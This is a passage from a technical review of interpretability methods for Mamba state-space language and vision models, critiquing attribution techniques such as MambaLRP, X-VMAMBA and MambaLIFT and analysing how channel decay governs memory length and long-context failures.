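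Here $P_{i,j}$ is the product of the decay factors from j+1 to i, and δ is 1 when its two subscripts are equal and 0 otherwise. A, a, h and α belong to channel d. With N state coordinates, each term becomes a sum over all N.

The term through Δ has two parts, one for forgetting and one for writing. The term through C appears only when the input and output positions are the same, because the layer computes $C_i$ from position i. *Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models* (2026) applies the product rule to the output in the same way, separating a change in the state from a change in C. If one differentiates with respect to values before the convolution, a token can also change Δ, B and C at the next few positions.

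When a layer's parameters are fixed, only the direct term remains, as *WaveSSM* (2026) shows for the derivative of the final state. Setting a token's value to zero in such a layer therefore changes the output by exactly that token's contribution.

The direct term exists only when d and e are the same channel. In a layer with 1,536 channels, the derivative for one pair of positions has 2,359,296 entries, and the hidden attention weights supply only part of each of the 1,536 diagonal entries. Inside the recurrence, one channel influences another only through Δ, B and C, so none of that influence appears in the heatmaps.

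Even the full derivative can greatly underestimate the effect of removing a token. In the toy channel, the last output changes by only −0.030 per unit of token 2's step size, because a step size of 3 has already erased nearly all of the earlier state. Extrapolating from this slope, reducing the step size to 0 would raise the output by 0.091, but the actual rise is 0.576.

### MambaLRP

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to Mamba. The method passes the class score back through the network as relevance. Its guiding principle is conservation, which means that the amount of relevance entering a step must equal the amount leaving it.

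They started from Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the score with respect to that input. Gradient × Input breaks conservation in three parts of the Mamba block, so they wrote a new rule for each.

For the SiLU activation, the rule holds the sigmoid constant. At an input of 2, this gives 1.76, which equals SiLU's output. Gradient × Input would multiply the input by SiLU's derivative and give 2.18, increasing the relevance by about a quarter. The whole-block weight also holds the sigmoid constant.

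In the recurrence, the excess relevance comes from the terms that pass through Δ, B and C. MambaLRP, the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, removes it by treating all three as constants in the backward pass, which makes the selective layer linear for that input. Each token's relevance is then proportional to its weight times its value. In the toy channel, tokens 1, 2 and 3 would get 0.030, 0 and 0.5, so token 2 would get no relevance for erasing token 1.

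Gating multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so Gradient × Input counts the relevance twice. MambaLRP instead assigns half the relevance to the recurrence's output and half to the gate. The gate depends only on the residual vector at the reading position, so this rule always assigns half of the gated output's relevance to that position, regardless of what the recurrence computed. Holding the gate constant scored 3.59 on the small Vision Mamba in the masking test described below, compared with 4.72 for the half-and-half rule.

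MambaLRP also holds the scale of each normalisation step constant and, for Vision Mamba, uses a modified rule in the convolutions. Because the rules only mark certain quantities as constants, an explanation takes one forward and one backward pass. The biases in linear and convolution layers absorb some relevance, so conservation isn't perfect.

For the masking test, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tracked the predicted class's score as they masked inputs. They measured the area under this score's curve when the least relevant inputs were masked first and subtracted the area when the most relevant were masked first, so a higher result is better. The table gives their results for images and for short biographies that the models classified by medical occupation. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one, and basic LRP uses standard rules except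 in the normalisation layers.

| Method | Vision Mamba, ImageNet | Mamba-130M, biographies | Mamba-2.8B, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.001 | 0.044 | −0.037 |
| Gradient × Input | −0.018 | 0.200 | −1.434 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.217 | 1.296 | 1.937 |
| Rollout of hidden attention | 2.427 | 2.228 | 2.241 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 2.676 | 3.126 | 5.326 |
| Basic LRP | 2.548 | 2.217 | 5.305 |
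| MambaLRP | 4.715 | 3.906 | 7.083 |

MambaLRP outperforms the other methods by a wide margin here, although the methods rank differently on other tests. For the language models, the researchers wrote their own versions of rollout and Mamba-Attribution because no code was available.

In their ablation, removing the rule for the recurrence let the terms through Δ, B and C back in. This lowered the score from 4.715 to 0.144 on ImageNet and from 1.978 to 0.577 on film reviews. By comparison, the ImageNet score fell only to 4.618 without the rule for the activation and to 4.022 without the rule for the gate. Including the extra terms as plain gradients therefore makes the map much worse at predicting the effects of masking. Tokens may still have substantial influence through selection, because a gradient is a poor estimate of a large change, as in the toy channel.

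The omission could matter in two of the paper's applications. In one, the researchers counted gendered words among the five most relevant tokens in each biography. For the "nurse" class, they found 5.8% with Mamba-130M and 24% with GPT2-base, an older Transformer, and concluded that Mamba depends less on gendered words. This count could miss a gendered word that mainly changed what the model kept from the rest of the text.

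A model had to retrieve the passkey 6300 from a long text that also included an instruction to pass the key to room 6300. The model answered correctly, but MambaLRP gave high relevance to the room number. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that the model used the wrong evidence. Changing the room number and running the model again would test this, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

### Influence scores from control theory

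In *X-VMAMBA*, Mabrok and Zafari (2025) take a different approach, based on controllability. In control theory, a system is controllable if its inputs can steer its state to any desired value. Mabrok and Zafari measure how strongly each image patch can steer a vision model's memory and how much of that change reaches the output.

The first heatmaps showed each patch's effect on the final state. Decay makes this effect tiny for early patches, and the heatmaps lit up mainly at the corners of the image, where the scans start and end. The classifier averages the outputs over all positions, so it doesn't use the final state.

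Their Jacobian score therefore adds up a patch's influence on every output from its own position onwards. (A Jacobian is a table of derivatives.) For one channel, this amounts to the sum of the absolute weights in one column of the hidden attention matrix,

$$s_j = \sum_{i \ge j} |\alpha_{i,j}|.$$

In the toy channel, the three tokens score 1.080, 4.820 and 0.5. Token 2 scores by far the highest, although its value is 0 and removing it would double the last output.

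The toy channel is a counterexample to Mabrok and Zafari's claim that their measure is "faithful by construction". Their derivative contains only the direct term, so it measures the effect of changing the value entering one channel while Δ, B and C stay fixed. Like any weight, it also leaves out the value itself.

The printed equations have two further problems. They mix two ways of numbering the states, which drops one decay factor from every later term and would raise token 1's score from 1.080 to 2.050. The formula also adds absolute values, while the accompanying algorithm adds the signed terms for later outputs before taking the absolute value, so opposite effects can cancel in the algorithm but not in the formula. Reproducing the heatmaps would require knowing which version produced them.

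The second measure uses the controllability Gramian, which summarises how far inputs can move each part of the state. With diagonal decay, as in Mamba, each state coordinate's score for a patch is

$$\frac{C^2\,\bar B^2}{1-a^2},$$

where a is the decay factor at that patch and $\bar B$ is its write strength, ΔB. (The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The score then sums over coordinates and averages over channels. It is fast to compute because it needs nothing from other positions.

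This formula assumes that the current decay factor applies at every later step and that every later position reads with the current C. Mabrok and Zafari present diagonal decay as the main assumption, which Mamba satisfies, but Mamba's decay also changes from token to token. Under the formula, the toy channel's scores would be 1.16, 9.02 and 0.40, and token 1 would score 1.16 whether or not the next token erased it. The researchers leave a Gramian for time-varying dynamics, the nonlinear steps between layers and a map for the whole network to future work.

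Mabrok and Zafari tested only the Jacobian version, on a medical vision model called MedMamba, with mammograms, photographs of skin lesions and microscope images of blood cells. The maps became more concentrated across the first three layers. In skin images, for example, high scores moved from general texture to the edge of the lesion. The scanning order also strongly affected the scores. They report no masking test, no comparison with outlines drawn by people and no scores for other methods, so the evidence that the maps explain the classifications is only visual.

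*Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) proposes a related score for the tokens of Mamba language models. It describes the score as approximating controllability weighted by observability, which is how much a change in the state shows in the output.

### MambaLIFT

Gradients can miss erasure because they describe tiny changes. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), a preprint awaiting peer review, instead compares the real input with a reference, such as an image of random noise. It explains the difference between the two class scores by dividing it among the pixels, blocks, scan directions and mechanisms inside the recurrence. The idea comes from DeepLIFT, an older method for other networks.

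The difficulty is that several factors change at once and then multiply each other. For a product ab that was $a^0b^0$ in the reference, MambaLIFT assigns

$$R_a = (a-a^0)\,\frac{b+b^0}{2}, \qquad R_b = (b-b^0)\,\frac{a+a^0}{2},$$

and the two shares sum exactly to the change in the product. This splits the joint effect of both changes equally. The recurrence writes the product of three factors, Δ, B and x, so Kakati and Puhan give each factor its own effect, half of each two-way interaction and a third of the three-way one. For a single product, this equals the Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory for dividing a joint result.

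In the recurrence, the method works backwards through these steps:

1. The output's relevance splits between C and the state, and the skip term gets its own share.
2. The state's relevance splits between the memory carried over from the previous step and the newly written product.
3. For the carried memory, one part goes to the change in the decay factor, and from there to Δ. The rest goes to the previous state, where the process repeats.
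4. The shares for Δ, B and C continue back to the channels from which the layer computed them.

The selection share is the sum of the shares for Δ, B and C. The relevance of the value x is split into a recurrent-content share for its route through the state and a skip share for its direct route. The memory share is the part of the relevance for Δ, B and recurrent content that reaches an output at least one step later. It overlaps with the selection and recurrent-content shares, so adding it to them would count some relevance twice.

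In the toy channel, if the reference differs from the real run only in token 2's step size (0 instead of 3), MambaLIFT assigns the entire difference, −0.576, to that step size. This value equals the removal effect, and the assignment correctly identifies how token 2 acted.

The shares can change with the choice of reference. If token 1's value is also 0 in the reference, the reference's last output is 0.5, and the difference to explain is only 0.030. Token 1's value then gets a share of 0.318, and token 2's step size gets −0.288, half its previous share. With either reference, the shares add up exactly to the difference from that reference's output.

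### How MambaLIFT performed

Kakati and Puhan used two sizes of VMamba, VMamba-T and VMamba-B. They chose their settings on 1,000 ImageNet images and ran the masking test on 1,000 others, replacing pixels with the mean colour. The scores have the same form as those for MambaLRP, although the models differ. For both MambaLIFT and Integrated Gradients, they averaged the maps over four noise references.

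| Method | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |

MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP is statistically significant for both models, but only 7% for the smaller model and 3% for the larger. With blurred pixels as the replacement, MambaLIFT met the criterion for "no worse than MambaLRP" on VMamba-T and for "equivalent to MambaLRP" on VMamba-B.

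Even MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP under mean-colour masking may have little to do with selection. On the images used to choose the settings, MambaLIFT scored at most 3.83 with a single mean-colour reference, while MambaLRP scored 3.85. MambaLIFT led when it used the four noise references, scoring 4.10. A rule for the convolutions made a much larger difference to both methods. Without it, MambaLRP scored 1.89 and MambaLIFT with noise references scored 2.79.

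The maps depend heavily on the reference. Black and mean-colour references gave almost the same average difference in class score, 8.93 and 8.94, but the pixel rankings of the two sets of maps had a correlation of only 0.11. The maps also depend on how MambaLIFT divides interactions. When Kakati and Puhan assigned interactions to whichever factor changed last, the shares still added up exactly to the score difference, but the new maps' correlation with the original maps was between 0.83 and 0.85. When they dropped the interactions of Δ, B and x, the shares added up to almost none of the score difference.

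In VMamba-T, recurrent content and the skip term together had a positive share in all 14 blocks, while selection had a negative share in nine. This could mean that selection often works against the predicted class. To test whether the shares predict the effect of changing a mechanism, the researchers set one mechanism in one block to its reference value and ran the rest of the model. They computed the correlation between the share and the drop in the class score.

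| Mechanism | Noise references | Mean colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection (Δ, B and C together) | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Step size only | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Recurrent content | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skip term | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Memory | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

The selection and memory shares have essentially no predictive value. With noise references, memory accounted for 30% of the score difference. But when the researchers replaced the carried memory with the reference's memory in all blocks, the class score rose by 29% of that difference. For very small changes, the shares and the measured effects agreed closely, so the mismatch comes from large changes and their interactions. Kakati and Puhan state that the decomposition doesn't estimate intervention effects or establish causes.

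The VMamba models in these tests have one state coordinate per channel and no output gate, so the results may not apply to language models with 16 or more coordinates per channel and a gate. On a consumer graphics card, MambaLIFT took 8.7 seconds per image with four references, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP, partly because MambaLIFT used higher numerical precision.

### Fixed parameters as a question about routing

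Someone who uses hidden attention could reply that holding Δ, B and C fixed is reasonable. It shows which values reached the output, given the Δ, B and C that the layer computed for this text. Researchers ask the same question of Transformers. The decomposition that Pitorro and Treviso modelled LaTIM on multiplies each token's value by its attention weight and treats that weight as fixed, although it also depends on the input.

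Softmax attention can also produce the same contrast as the toy channel. Suppose three tokens have attention weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and values of 1, 0 and 1. The output is 0.2. Without the second token, the other two weights become 0.5 each and the output is 1. The second token has the largest weight, but its contribution is 0 and its removal effect is −0.8.

This is a good defence of the maps as accounts of routing. But in the Transformer example, a reader can work out how removing a token would change the layer's output from the values and the row of weights, because the remaining weights only need rescaling to sum to 1. A reader can't do this from a Mamba row, because the weights 0.030, 1.820 and 0.5 don't show whether token 2 or token 3 erased token 1. The calculation is simple with the step sizes and the separate state coordinates, so anyone publishing a Mamba heatmap could include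 the step sizes beside it.

The test results give the defence some support. MambaLRP holds the parameters fixed and predicts the effects of masking far better than plain gradients do. MambaLIFT gains little on the same kind of test from giving credit to selection. Neither result shows that selection has little effect, because the patches that replace the masked ones set their own step sizes.

Comparing two interventions on a trained model would measure the effect more directly. The first sets a token's value to 0 in one channel and keeps the saved Δ, B and C, which changes that channel's output by exactly the token's contribution. The second also sets the token's step size to 0 in that channel, as in the toy example. The difference between the two outputs is the effect of the forgetting that the token caused in that channel. None of the three papers reports this comparison for individual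 tokens and channels.

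## How far back a channel remembers

Per-channel maps show the length of a channel's memory better than they show any of its other properties. How much a channel keeps between two positions depends only on its decay rates and step sizes, so a reader can measure it without knowing what the channel stored. Researchers have mostly used such measurements to explain why Mamba language models often fail on texts much longer than their training texts.

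### Cumulative decay and receptive field

The cumulative decay between positions j and i is the product of the decay factors from j+1 to i. Despite the name, it gives the share of a state coordinate's content at j that remains at i, so a value near 1 means almost no loss. If Δ times the size of A averages r per token, the share left after n tokens is exp(−rn). This share falls to 0.001 after about 6.9/r tokens, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9.

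| r | Half left after | 0.001 left after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 tokens | 69 tokens |
| 0.01 | 69 tokens | 691 tokens |
| 0.001 | 693 tokens | 6,908 tokens |

A channel's receptive field is how far back its weights stay above a chosen threshold. It depends on how strongly the channel writes and reads as well as on decay, because all of these affect the weights. Suppose two channels both have r = 0.001, with B and C equal to 1. The first has Δ = 0.001 and A = −1, while the second has Δ = 0.1 and A = −0.01. Their weights decay at the same rate, but the first channel's start at 0.001 and the second's at 0.1. With a threshold of 0.001, the second has a receptive field of about 4,600 tokens and the first has none.

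### The Mamba Mean Distance

Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024), in *DeciMamba*, introduced a measure that needs no threshold, the Mamba Mean Distance. It takes the absolute weights in the last row of a channel's matrix, divides them by their total and uses them to average the distances to the earlier tokens:

$$\sum_{j \le L} \frac{|\alpha_{L,j}|}{\sum_{k \le L} |\alpha_{L,k}|}\,(L-j).$$

The toy channel's last row is 0.030, 1.820 and 0.5, at distances of 2, 1 and 0, so its mean distance is 0.80 tokens.

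Ben-Kish and colleagues trained language models with 80 million parameters on texts of various lengths and averaged the measure over all channels, all layers and 100 test texts. As the test texts got longer, the mean distance grew but fell sharply as a share of the text's length. They conclude that the training length limits how much of a text the model uses.

A channel whose decay rate never changes would produce both curves. With r = 0.001 and otherwise equal weights, the mean distance is about 690 tokens in a text of 2,000 and about 1,000 tokens in a text of 16,000. As a share of the text's length, the mean distance falls from 34% to 6%.

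The step sizes in individual layers are more informative. Ben-Kish and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba-130M to find a five-digit passkey in texts of 2,000 tokens, then added up the step size Δ from the second token to the end of longer texts. In most layers the sum was large from the start and grew in proportion to the length. In layers 16 and 17, which have the longest reach, it started small and then grew in a way they describe as exponential. A constant average step size would make the sum grow in proportion to the length, so the steps in these two layers must get larger on long texts. The layers therefore forget faster per token on long texts, where they would need to forget more slowly. In layer 16, the step sizes mark the passkey's position clearly up to about the 10,000th token and become noisy after that.

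DeciMamba shortens the text inside the network. In layers with a high mean distance, it ranks the tokens by Δ, averaged over channels, and keeps only a fixed number of the highest. With this change, a model fine-tuned on texts of 2,000 tokens found every passkey in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The unmodified model succeeded 80% of the time at 16,000 tokens and never at 32,000. Dropping tokens worked best when it started at layer 12 and failed completely when it started at layer 8.

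Ben-Kish and colleagues also tried dropping tokens at random in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. On long texts, this gave a lower perplexity, meaning better next-token prediction, than keeping every token. Some of DeciMamba's benefit may therefore come simply from giving the recurrence fewer tokens.

### Local and global channels

DeciMamba treats all the channels in a layer alike, but Ye and colleagues looked at channels individually. They sampled five from layer 12 of Mamba-130M, plotted their weights on a logarithmic scale for a text of 2,000 tokens, the model's training length, and outlined the region where weights exceeded 0.001. This region was a band along the diagonal in three channels, which they call local, and covered the whole text in the other two, which they call global.

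When the same channels were drawn for a text of 16,000 tokens, the global ones didn't extend to the new length, so the last tokens had almost no weight on the early part of the text. A larger set of 48 randomly chosen channels showed the same pattern.

Ye and colleagues sort channels automatically by cumulative decay instead of by weights. A channel counts as global if its cumulative decay over the training length, averaged over the state coordinates, exceeds a threshold θ. For each model, they tried 11 values of θ on LongBench-E, a set of 13 long-text tasks, and kept the one with the highest average accuracy. The last column of the table shows how long a coordinate exactly at the threshold takes to fall to 0.001. Zamba2 is a hybrid with some attention.

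| Model | Training length | θ | Tokens until 0.001 is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B | 2,000 | 10⁻³⁰ | 200 |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 4,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 2,400 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | 2,000 | 0.05 | 4,600 |

In Mamba-1.4B, a "global" channel may lose 99.9% of a token's content within 200 tokens, a tenth of the training length, so "global" can't mean the same thing here as it does in the maps. In practice, θ is a tuned setting that decides which channels the method changes.

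### Skipping tokens in the global channels

The method, LongMamba, doesn't change local channels but makes global channels skip tokens with small step sizes. For a skipped token, it sets the decay factor to 1 and the write to 0, so the channel's memory stays the same. Ye and colleagues choose the step-size cut-off for each channel and text length so that the total decay over the long text roughly matches the channel's usual total over a text of the training length. They estimate typical step sizes from five sample texts and don't retrain the model.

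A channel with r = 0.001 keeps 13.5% of its first token's content after 2,000 tokens and about a ten-millionth after 16,000. To keep 13.5% after 16,000 tokens, the filter has to remove seven eighths of the total step size. It removes the smallest steps first, so it skips at least seven eighths of the tokens.

| Model | Unmodified | DeciMamba | LongMamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B | 8.37 | 13.38 | 17.33 |
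| Mamba2-1.3B | 8.21 | – | 17.34 |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 11.43 | – | 17.82 |

These are average accuracies on LongBench-E, in percent. The gain of up to 4.8 times that Ye and colleagues advertise comes from one task, TriviaQA, where Mamba2-1.3B went from 10.08 to 48.74. The averages of the two pure Mamba models roughly doubled, from a low base.

Ye and colleagues tuned θ on LongBench-E, so these scores are probably a little high. The same settings also helped on RULER, where Zamba2's average rose from 7.00 to 31.58 at 16,000 tokens and from 2.72 to 13.83 at 32,000. The larger Falcon-Mamba-7B gained less, rising from 23.4 to 26.2 on the full LongBench.

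### Does it matter which channels skip tokens?

LongMamba's success would support the division into local and global channels if the same filter worked much worse on other channels. Filtering only local channels, or an equal number of random ones, would test this, but Ye and colleagues report neither experiment.

Their closest evidence for the division comes from varying θ on Mamba2-1.3B, since a lower threshold also filters heads that forget faster. The average was 17.34 at θ = 0.05, 16.61 at 0.01 and 14.87 at 0.00001. Filtering the extra heads removed up to 2.5 points of a 9.1-point gain. This gives the division some support, but most of the improvement remains even with a poor choice of heads. The tuned threshold for Mamba-1.4B is evidence against the division, because it includes channels with quite short memories.

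*LAMB* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same first author, acknowledges that the reasons token filtering works are still largely unknown. It uses attention patterns to guide the filtering.

A method that does not divide the channels can do about as well on one measure. *Mamba Modulation* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares LongMamba with scaling A by the same constant throughout the network. The table gives the perplexity of Mamba2-1.3B on books.

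| Method | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 9.52 | 115.65 | 1,479.45 |
| LongMamba | 10.12 | 11.61 | 13.55 |
| Constant scaling of A | 11.12 | 12.71 | 13.22 |

Constant scaling does slightly more harm at 2,000 tokens, which is expected if it disturbs heads that were working well. At 64,000 tokens it is marginally better, but perplexity is a weak test of long memory because a model can predict most words from the last few sentences. On Mamba-1.4B, constant scaling raised perplexity at 2,000 tokens from 9.67 to 44.68.

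Lu and colleagues got much lower perplexities by calibrating a separate factor for each layer, reaching 4.72 at 64,000 tokens. But this also cut perplexity at 2,000 tokens, the training length, to 4.38, less than half the unmodified model's, so a longer memory can't account for the whole gain.

*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh et al., 2025) provides the most direct causal test. The researchers gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of short facts, such as "Mike likes Sara", and asked for one of them at the end. The model recalled the first and last facts best. The researchers then looked for channels in which more than 70% of the state coordinates kept at least 0.7 of their content from the first token to the end of the list. These channels were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17.

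In the three layers with the most such channels, they set the channels' decay factors to zero at the first fact, which erases what the channels held at that point. Recall of the first fact dropped sharply. Doing the same to an equal number of random channels changed little. A similar intervention worked on Mamba-1.4B with looser thresholds, though the effect was weaker on lists of 32 facts, where the model already struggled to recall the first one.

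This is good evidence that the model depends on long-memory channels for early information. But the distances are short. A list of eight facts has about 32 tokens, while a coordinate that just passes the test would take about 600 tokens to fall to 0.001. Many random channels would have lost the first fact anyway, so erasing them early could have little effect. Comparing channels with equally long memories but different contents would show whether memory length alone determines which channels matter.

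### Forgetting too much or too little

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure on long texts to forgetting, but the loss of distant information can't by itself explain such a large rise in perplexity. A model that had lost only the distant text could still use the last 2,000 tokens, so its perplexity should stay near its value at that length. Lu and colleagues measured a rise from 9.52 to 1,479.

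In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that Mamba-2 forgets too little. They plotted how much of the first token remained in eight heads of layer 38 of a 370-million-parameter model. After 8,000 tokens, the training length they give, three heads still kept more than 0.997 of it. At that rate, the share a head keeps would take about 18 million tokens to fall to 0.001. Old information then builds up in the model's fixed-size memory and interferes with newer information. This would explain why the models they tested failed to retrieve even very recent passkeys in texts that were too long.

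They tested this by making the model forget more. Multiplying every decay factor by 0.9999 and every write by 0.75, without retraining, reduced the failure on long texts, though it made predictions worse on short ones. Another version subtracted old content so that the memory held only a recent window of tokens, and this also helped. (The "LongMamba" in their comparison is an unrelated method from 2023.)

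Chen and colleagues trace the problem to training texts too short to fill the model's state, which let the model do well in training without learning to forget. In their experiments, the training length needed for the model to learn to forget grew in proportion to the size of the state.

When LongMamba's filter skips a token, the channel's memory doesn't decay, which helps if the channel forgets too fast, and nothing is added to it, which helps if the channel is overfull. DeciMamba and random dropping have the same two effects, so the success of these methods can't show which problem the model had. Removing only the decay for the skipped tokens, and then only the writes, would distinguish between the two problems.

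The constant scaling of A is also hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues tried factors of 2 and 3, and multiplying A itself by 2 would make every head forget faster, the opposite of LongMamba's aim. But they sometimes describe the change as scaling A and sometimes as scaling its logarithm, which would affect large and small values of A differently. Their diagnosis includes both states that grow too large and states that shrink too much. In Mamba2-1.3B, the largest size of a layer's state grew from 131 at 1,000 tokens to 1,158 at 64,000, while the smallest fell from 0.0046 to 0.0005.

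Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction*, review these explanations and conclude that the causes remain unclear. They trained Mamba models to redraw handwritten characters from randomly placed patches. Accuracy was best when a model read about twice the maximum number of patches used in training. Beyond about four times that maximum, the results were worse than guessing the average patch. Changing the number of state coordinates didn't affect this, so they couldn't reproduce the link to state size that Chen and colleagues found. The models Rathjens and colleagues trained use Mamba-1 and have a width of only 16, so the disagreement may come from the set-up.

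Their clearest result is that training length influences how fast a model replaces its memory, even when the architecture is the same. They showed the models 16,384 patches of one character and then 16,384 of another. Halfway through the second character, a model trained on up to 1,024 patches drew only the new one, while a model trained on up to 4,096 still drew traces of the old one. Adding a token that gave the sequence length improved accuracy within the training range, presumably because the model could then adjust how fast it replaced its memory.

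### What a measured memory length leaves open

Slow decay shows that a channel could retain a token, but the channel may never have stored it, or the layer may not read it out. Other tokens in the same state coordinates can also make the token impossible to recover. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* tests retention by measuring how well a text can be rebuilt from Mamba's memory.

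For a model with 130 million parameters, this 2025 paper reports that the word-overlap score fell from 98.6 for texts of 4 tokens to 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256. Earlier tokens were missing more often than recent ones. Much of the 256-token text was lost even though a text of that length fits easily inside a global channel's receptive field. The network that rebuilds the text may have caused some of the errors.

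Averaging over state coordinates can hide a long memory. In a Mamba-1 channel with Δ = 0.001 and its 16 decay rates at their starting values, −1 to −16, the slowest coordinate keeps 13.5% of its content after 2,000 tokens and the fastest keeps about 10⁻¹⁴ of its content. The average is just under 0.01, so the channel would count as local under a threshold of 0.05, even though one coordinate is slow. Airlangga and colleagues use a criterion that is even stricter for mixed channels, because it requires most of the coordinates to be slow. Mamba-2 avoids this problem because all the coordinates in a head decay at the same rate.

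Memory length also changes with the input. A channel that keeps nearly everything until a single token clears it can have the same average r as one that fades steadily. To measure how repetition affects step sizes, Airlangga and colleagues repeated one token every 2 to 64 positions in 64-token sequences. Frequent repetition lowered the average step size Δ, which should slow forgetting. Yet early tokens in those sequences contributed less to the final state, so the average Δ didn't predict how much of the early input survived there.

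Any threshold divides channels into two classes, even if they lie on a continuum, so it doesn't show that they form two distinct groups. The clearest grouping appears in a related architecture. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model with 15 identical memory heads whose decay depends on the input, as in Mamba. After training, the heads' retention curves fell into a fast pool and a slow pool, although nothing in the design separates them.

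In Mamba-2, the evidence so far that heads vary widely in how fast they decay is clearer than the evidence that they form two groups, fast and slow. Lu and colleagues found values of exp(−A), with A taken as positive, from near 0 to near 1 across the layers of Mamba2-1.3B. These values give the decay at a step size of 1, but step sizes vary, so heads with the same A can still have very different memory lengths. A histogram of every head's cumulative decay, measured over many texts, would show whether there is a gap between fast and slow heads.

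Cumulative decay remains a common explanation for why Mamba models forget. *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026) argues that stability requires the decay factor to average at most 1 − ε, for some small positive ε, so old information must fade exponentially. How fast it fades depends on ε. At 0.001, a token's contribution falls to a thousandth of its original size after about 6,900 tokens. In the slowest heads that Chen and colleagues measured, ε is below one in a million, so decay makes almost no difference over any text the model is likely to read.

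## What information a channel carries

A channel with slow decay can keep information for hundreds of tokens, but its decay rate doesn't indicate what that information is. Readers often try to infer this from the heatmap. If a channel's weights are high on the names of cities, they conclude that it carries information about cities.

For this conclusion to hold, the weight has to reflect what the channel stored, and the stored value has to get through the gate and the output projection. A single channel also has to be a meaningful unit, and other channels must not cancel its information or hold copies of it. There are good reasons to doubt each of these assumptions.

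### What a channel takes from a token

A heatmap of a channel's hidden attention weights shows how heavily the channel weights each position, but not what information it carries from there. At each position, the channel's row of the input projection reduces the whole residual vector to a single number, which the convolution and activation then modify. The hidden attention weight only multiplies the result.

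A high weight on "Paris" therefore doesn't show what information the channel carries. The channel's number there might be large because the word is a place, because it has a capital letter or because it follows a preposition. In a deep layer, the residual vector at "Paris" also contains whatever earlier layers moved there, so the number may depend on a word from the previous sentence. Finding out what the number tracks requires comparing it, rather than the weight, across many texts.

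A channel's attention weights don't show by themselves which tokens contributed to its output. This is clearest in Mamba-2, where all the channels in a head have the same weights. Suppose two channels in a head both have the toy channel's last row of weights, 0.030, 1.820 and 0.5. If the first channel has the values 1, 0 and 1, it outputs 0.530. If the second has the values 0, 2 and 0, it outputs 3.640. Their heatmaps are identical, but the first channel's output comes only from tokens 1 and 3, and the second's comes only from token 2.

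Mamba-1 channels have different hidden attention heatmaps, but the layer computes Δ and B from all the channels together. A channel's weights can therefore rise on city names because other channels encode that a token is a city name, while the channel's own value at those tokens encodes something else.

Part of the content may be shared across channels. All the channels in a Mamba-1 layer use the same B, whose entries work like a label on the stored number. In the associative recall task described earlier, B encoded the key and x held the value, so only the two together represented the pair.

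### What leaves the layer

Each channel has one fixed column in the output projection, so it can push the residual stream only forwards or backwards along one direction. Training sets this column separately from the row that determines what the channel reads, so a channel could respond to city names and mainly raise the score of a comma.

The gate can flip the sign of the recurrence's output as well as scale it, because SiLU's output goes down to about −0.28. If the recurrence outputs 2, a gate of 3 gives 6 and a gate of −0.2 gives −0.4. The same memory can therefore raise a word's score at one position and lower it at another.

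In an early study of facts in Mamba, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) edited these projections with ROME. This method changes a fact in a Transformer by making a rank-one change to one weight matrix, so that the matrix produces a new output for one pattern of inputs. They could edit facts in a range of layers and got the best results in the output projection. In early layers, edits to the projection that feeds the recurrence also altered unrelated facts. Edits to the gate's projection became unpredictable after layer 30.

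Each successful edit is a rank-one change to a layer's output projection, and it responds to a pattern across all of that layer's channels. Its success is evidence that the pattern identifies the subject, such as Michael Jordan, but not that any single channel does.

### Why the channel axes are not arbitrary

A Mamba model's residual stream has no natural axes. After moving the normalisation layers' learned scales into the projections, one could rotate every vector in the stream, adjust the projections that read and write it, and get exactly the same predictions. The 40th entry of the rotated vector would be a mixture of the old entries, so the 40th entry has no special status in the architecture.

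Rotating a Mamba model's channels changes its computation because several steps treat each channel separately. Each channel has its own convolution filter, its own gate and, in Mamba-1, its own step size, and SiLU acts on one number at a time. For example, if two channels have the values 1 and −1, SiLU turns them into 0.731 and −0.269. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives 1.414 and 0, which SiLU turns into 1.138 and 0. Rotating back then gives 0.804 and −0.804.

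In Mamba-2, the recurrence treats all channels of a head the same way, so rotating their values before the recurrence and rotating them back afterwards wouldn't change the output. Only the convolution and activation before the recurrence and the gate after it depend on which axes are used as channels.

Fixed axes make it sensible to measure channels and switch them off, but they don't guarantee that each channel has one meaning. The neurons in a Transformer's feed-forward layers also pass through an activation one at a time, yet researchers find that many of them respond to several unrelated things. One common explanation is superposition, in which a network that needs more features than it has dimensions represents them as overlapping directions, which it can do if few features are active at once. Each feature then involves many channels, which it shares with other features, and nothing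 in a Mamba block prevents this.

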